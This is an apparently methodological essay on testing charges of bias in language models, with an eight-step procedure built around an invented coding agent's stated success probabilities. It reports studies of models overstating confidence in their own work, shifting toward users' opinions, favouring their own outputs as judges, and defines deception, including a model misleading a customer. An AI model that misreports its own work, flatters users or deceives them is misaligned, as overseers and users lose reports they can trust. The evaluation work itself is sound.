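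Atwell and colleagues call this a "compensatory distortion". In their BASIL tests, which measured models against their own Bayesian estimates, a user's opinion increased Claude Haiku 4.5's error by only 0.4 points overall, but that figure combines two larger, opposite effects. The error grew by 3.2 points when the opinion raised an estimate that was already too high, and shrank by 9.1 points when it raised one that was too low.

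Such a model is accurate only when the user happens to push it in the right direction. If the user in the example had expected failure, an equally strong push would have lowered the estimate from 55% to about 41%, which is 29 points too low. If a developer removed the sycophancy without correcting the weak updating, the estimate would be 55%. The model would then be less accurate than before whenever users pushed in the right direction, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the repair had failed.

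### Who should bear the burden of proof?

How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on what will happen if they are wrong. A false alarm means acting against a bias that isn't there, and a missed bias means leaving a real one alone. In standard decision theory, it makes sense to act if the credence that the model is biased is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed bias)

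The table applies this rule to the two results from the start of the section, which led to credences of 60% and 94%. The costs are illustrative.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm compared with a missed bias | Threshold | At 60% | At 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a model that will advise hospital patients | One-ninth | 10% | Delay | Delay |
| Retrain a model | Equal | 50% | Retrain | Retrain |
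| Publish a claim that a model is biased | Nine times | 90% | Don't publish | Publish |

In the hospital example, the evaluator's initial credence of 50% that the model is biased was already above the threshold, so the burden is on the developer to provide evidence that it is not. If the pattern was absent, the credence would fall only to 20%, and a clean result from the matched control alone would lower it to about 17%. If the tests were independent, clean results on both would lower it to 5%, and the model could go ahead.

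This arrangement also makes sense because developers usually have the conversation logs and training data needed to check a rational explanation, while an outside evaluator may have no way to find out how often users' objections are right.

Whether to retrain is a harder decision. A developer who retrained with a 60% credence that the model is biased would have a 40% chance of correcting a bias that wasn't there. Running the matched control first would reduce the chance of a wrong decision to 14%, because the credence would rise to 96% or fall to 24%. The control would be worth running unless it was very expensive or caused a harmful delay.

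Correcting a bias that a model doesn't have can make the model worse. Training a calibrated model to sound less sure makes it underconfident. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure from users, it also became much worse at correcting its mistakes after seeing evidence.

Benoît and Dubra give an economic example of why the diagnosis matters. Two firms are deciding whether to enter a market that only one can enter profitably. If each irrationally believes it has a 3/4 chance of being the more skilled, both enter and lose money on average. Rational firms that each have good evidence of their own skill also enter more often than firms without such evidence, but they break even on average. A regulator who saw only the extra entry might try to discourage both kinds of firm, although only the irrational firms are making a mistake.

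Acting on suspicion is more justified when the action is mild and easy to reverse. If a model's answers at 90% confidence have been right only 75% of the time on similar questions, a user should treat the next such answer as about 75% likely to be right, whether or not the model reasoned badly. Dorst similarly argues that people's calibration scores are a good guide to improving their future judgments but a poor guide to how rational their past ones were. A developer could display the corrected figure next to each answer without changing the model.

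Researchers can publish a statistic without claiming that it shows bias, but if they do make that claim, they should state their standard of proof. Benoît and Dubra describe a strict standard and a lax one. Under the strict standard, data count as overconfident only if no reasonable interpretation of people's answers makes them rational. Under the lax standard, it is enough that one reasonable interpretation fails to make them rational. The American drivers' answers about safety in Svenson's survey would meet only the lax standard, because they are irrational only if the drivers reported medians.

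## How to test a charge of bias step by step

Official guidance on evaluating models doesn't yet cover charges of bias. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Japan, the UK and the US, developed *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It explains how to choose and run automated tests, but it doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way or how to interpret results, and a charge of bias involves both. The eight steps below, which no single source sets out in this form, combine the economists' tests with controls from recent studies of models and with guidance on statistics.

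In an invented example, a software agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using tools) attempts 400 programming tasks and succeeds on 280, or 70%. After finishing each task, and before anyone tests the work, it states the probability that it succeeded. It gives a probability of at least 80% for 320 of the tasks. An observer calls the agent overconfident because it was highly confident 320 times but succeeded only 280 times.

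### Step 1: State the charge as a claim about individual beliefs

"The agent is overconfident" could mean that it fails too often, misjudges its work, or favors its own work over other people's. An evaluator can test the more specific charge that, on many of the 320 tasks, the agent stated more confidence than its evidence warranted.

Evaluators often skip this step or leave it vague. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. About 78% of them defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

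*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues in which evaluators start from the claim and then check whether the evidence supports it. The framework includes discriminant validity, which is whether a test can distinguish a property from similar ones. A test of an agent's confidence in its own work has poor discriminant validity if an agent that is overconfident in general would get the same result as one that favors itself.

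### Step 2: Write down the best unbiased explanation

Suppose the agent runs a quick check on its work before stating a probability of success. Its work passes the check on 320 tasks, 256 of them successes, and fails the check on another 80, 24 of them successes. An agent that knew these rates should be 80% sure it succeeded on each task that passed the check and 30% sure on each of the others. Its average credence would be 70%, the same as its success rate.

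So a rational agent can be 80% sure of success on 320 tasks and succeed 280 times overall. The data pass the share test because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is less than the success rate of 0.70. At that success rate, a rational agent could be at least 80% sure on up to 350 tasks.

The explanation should be specific enough to investigate. If the agent's logs show that it never checks its work, the evaluator needs to find other evidence that could have justified the agent's confidence.

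### Step 3: Work out what the explanation forbids

If the explanation forbids nothing that the evaluator can measure, the evaluation can't support the charge and the evaluator should design another one. Here it forbids several things, apart from small differences due to luck:

- Fewer than 256 of the 320 tasks succeed (the hit-rate test).
- The agent's average credence over all 400 tasks differs from 70% (the average test).
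- The agent's credence in a piece of work depends on who supposedly did it, when the author's name says nothing about quality.

The evaluator should choose the 80% threshold before seeing the results. Someone who tried every threshold and reported only the worst result would sometimes find a failure by chance.

### Step 4: Collect a credence and an outcome for every task

Of the 320 tasks, 232 succeed, or 72.5%. That is 24 fewer than the 256 that were due, so the agent fails the hit-rate test. (In the terms of that test, 0.58 is less than 0.64.)

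Suppose the evaluator also recorded the exact credences. They average 88% on the 320 tasks and 58% on the other 80. The average across all 400 tasks is 82%, so the agent fails the average test too. Since 48 of those 80 tasks (60%) succeed, the lower credences were about right, and the problem is in the high ones.

The recorded outcomes can also be wrong. The International Network advises evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgment on a representative sample. In the example, 88 of the 320 tasks are recorded as failures. If 24 of those were good work that a faulty test rejected, the shortfall would disappear. The evaluator should also check some of the recorded successes, because reviewing only the failures could correct mistakes in just one direction.

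Real agents have shown much larger gaps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a hard programming benchmark. A separate copy of each model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
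| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The tasks may have been harder than the models had reason to expect, so part of each gap could come from a wrong prior.

### Step 5: Add a matched control

The agent in the example might be overconfident about all programming work or only about its own. To find out, the evaluator can show it the same 400 pieces of work again in new conversations, once labeled as its own and once labeled as another model's. The evaluator should state in the prompt that the other model succeeds as often as the agent does, because otherwise the label could be evidence about quality.

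The evaluator should use all 400 pieces, not just the 320 that got high credences, because regression to the mean would tend to lower those credences on a second reading regardless of the label.

The work succeeded 70% of the time, and the agent's average credences might come out in any of these ways:

| Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 82% | It is overconfident about this kind of work, whoever did it. |
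| 82% | 70% | It is overconfident only about its own work. |
| 82% | 76% | It is overconfident about all such work, and more so about its own. |
| 82% | 90% | It is overconfident about all such work, but less so about its own. |
| 70% | 70% | Its overconfidence depended on something in the original conversation. |

The second row could also mean that the agent gives 82% to any unlabeled work and becomes more skeptical when told that another model did it. In that case, the skepticism happens to cancel out a general overconfidence. An evaluator can distinguish the two readings by adding a third condition with no label.

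Chae and colleagues made this comparison with their ten judges. Six scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it had no label, and lower when it was labeled as another model's. But Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

Equal credences under the two labels don't fully rule out that the agent favors itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged the same action more favorably when it appeared in their own earlier turn, although telling them they had written it made little difference.

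Relabeling the same work is a better test than comparing different pieces of work. Kaddour and colleagues compared different pieces of work on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own code an average of 74% and Gemini's code 51%. This difference could reflect self-preference, but some of it may have been warranted, because GPT's code also worked more often over the full 100 tasks. Gemini gave GPT's code 91% and its own 72%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of code, and Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference can't explain their main result.

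### Step 6: Check that the credences are coherent

In another new conversation, the evaluator asks for the probability that each piece of work *failed*. If the agent's answers average 19%, they are close to the 18% implied by its average of 82% for success.

If the agent's estimates of its chance of success average 82% but its estimates of its chance of failure average 30%, it has given success both an 82% and a 70% chance. The second figure matches its actual success rate, so the charge of overconfidence would depend on how the evaluator worded the question. The inconsistency is itself a fault, but the evaluator couldn't conclude that the agent believed it had an 82% chance of success. Li and colleagues found gaps of about this size in a real model.

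### Step 7: Allow for sampling error and related tasks

Even a calibrated agent will sometimes fall short by luck. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. If each of the 320 tasks had exactly an 80% chance of success, the standard error of the number of successes would be:

√(320 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 7.2

The shortfall of 24 is about 3.4 standard errors, and luck would produce one that large less than once in 1,000 evaluations. This calculation favors the agent, because it assumes the lowest chance of success that would justify its answers. Benoît and colleagues similarly favored their students by comparing the results with the rational population most likely to produce them.

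Many evaluators don't do this kind of calculation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the test sets they reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

#### Small samples

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that this formula makes the interval too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

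The formula doesn't work when an agent succeeds on every task, because it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. For 20 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%. For the 320 tasks in the example, both methods give an interval of roughly 67% to 77%, which is below the 80% that the agent needed.

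#### Related tasks

The figure of 3.4 standard errors assumes that the tasks are unrelated. Suppose instead that they come from 40 codebases with ten tasks each, and that the agent gave at least 80% on eight tasks from each codebase. If the agent misunderstands how a codebase works, it may fail several tasks for that one reason.

Evaluators can correct for this with a clustered standard error, which takes account of how outcomes vary together within each group. When the groups are the same size, the correction is:

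clustered standard error = usual standard error × √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group, and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks in the same group. *r* is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the tasks always succeed or fail together.

| Correlation within a codebase | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors | Chance of a shortfall this large |
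|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 3.4 | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 12.6 | 1.9 | About 3% |
| 1 | 20.2 | 1.2 | About 12% |

A correlation of 0.3 turns a very strong result into a borderline one. Corrections can be larger than those in the table. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work by Miller in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. Bowyer and colleagues add that even clustered standard errors are unreliable with little data, and suggest Bayesian methods instead.

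The agent's exact credences imply 328 successes across the 400 tasks, but there were only 280. That shortfall of 48 is more than 6 standard errors if the tasks are unrelated, and still about 3 if the correlation is 0.3. The average test therefore counts against the agent even when the hit-rate test is borderline. However, it relies on a stronger assumption, that the agent's "88%" means 88% and not just "at least 80%".

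An evaluator who wants more precision can add tasks or repeat existing ones. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two sources of variation. Results vary between tasks because a model is better at some than others, and within a task because the model answers it differently each time. Repeating tasks reduces only the variation within them.

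NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. An evaluator who says the agent is overconfident about programming in general, and not just about these 400 tasks, is making a claim about the wider set and must use the larger margin of error.

The comparison between labels needs its own standard error. Because each piece of work appears under both labels, the evaluator should calculate the difference for each piece and average the differences. This removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 1 point with 400 unrelated tasks but 4 points with 25. With 25 tasks, an evaluator could easily miss a label effect of 5 points.

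### Step 8: Report which explanations survive

The failed tests reject the hypothesis that the agent's confidence was warranted by its evidence and based on a correct prior, but they don't identify the cause. The agent may have weighed its evidence badly, learned in training to sound sure, or met tasks harder than it had reason to expect.

Benoît and colleagues point out that in the last case the evaluator may be the one who is mistaken, because the agent's credences might be right on average across easier and harder batches of tasks. The evaluator would discover this by testing several batches from different sources, but not by adding more tasks from the same hard batch.

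As with the company's unreliable documents, the evaluator can also tell the agent its true success rate of 70% and see whether its average credence falls from 82% to about 70%.

An agent's average confidence can fall without the agent getting better at recognizing its failures. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 12 points for code that failed and by 11 points for code that worked. This made it less overconfident but no better at telling failing code from working code.

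Suppose that the agent in the example gives about 82% under either label and with no label, that its answers about failure are consistent with this, and that its average hardly changes when it learns its success rate. Further batches give similar results. The evaluator could then write:

> The agent was more confident in this kind of work than its evidence warranted. Luck, inconsistent answers and ignorance of its own success rate do not explain this overconfidence. It was equally overconfident about work labeled as another model's. We have not established the cause.

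If the average had instead fallen to 70%, the evaluator should report that the agent overestimated its success rate and corrected itself when told. The overestimate would still matter to anyone relying on the agent's estimates, but it would be apparent overconfidence and not good evidence of true overconfidence.

### The four charges

The same steps apply to sycophancy, self-preference and deception, but the evaluator needs different information for each. The results in the last column also have to be larger than sampling error could explain.

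| Charge | Usual statistic | Unbiased explanation | Extra data needed | Result that would establish the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | The questions were harder than the model had reason to expect. | A credence and an outcome for every question, and what the model knew about the difficulty | Confidence still exceeds accuracy on a fair sample after the model learns how often it is right on such questions. |
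| Sycophancy | How often the model changes its answer when a user disagrees | Users who object are often right. | How often such users are right, the model's credences before and after, and its response to the same claim from a stranger | The model moves further than the user's reliability warrants, and further than it does for an equally reliable stranger. |
| Self-preference | How often a judge chooses its own answer | Its answers are better, or it can't tell which answer is better. | An independent measure of quality, and other models' answers that match its own in quality and style | The judge gives its own answers more credence than matched answers from other models. |
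| Deception | How often the model makes false statements | It believes them, is playing a part, or is following an instruction to say something false. | What it believes in the same conversation, whether it takes the situation as real, and how it responds when the listener's beliefs change | The model asserts what it believes is false, outside any fiction, and adjusts what it says according to what will mislead the listener. |

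For self-preference, the closest existing test is the matched control that Roytburg and colleagues used. The table also requires matching on style, to rule out a preference for familiar prose, but an evaluator who only wants to know whether a leaderboard is fair can skip this.

A model that followed an instruction to mislead a customer would not meet the strict standard for deception if its wording never varied with what the customer believed. An evaluator who had evidence of what the model believed could still report that it knowingly made false statements.
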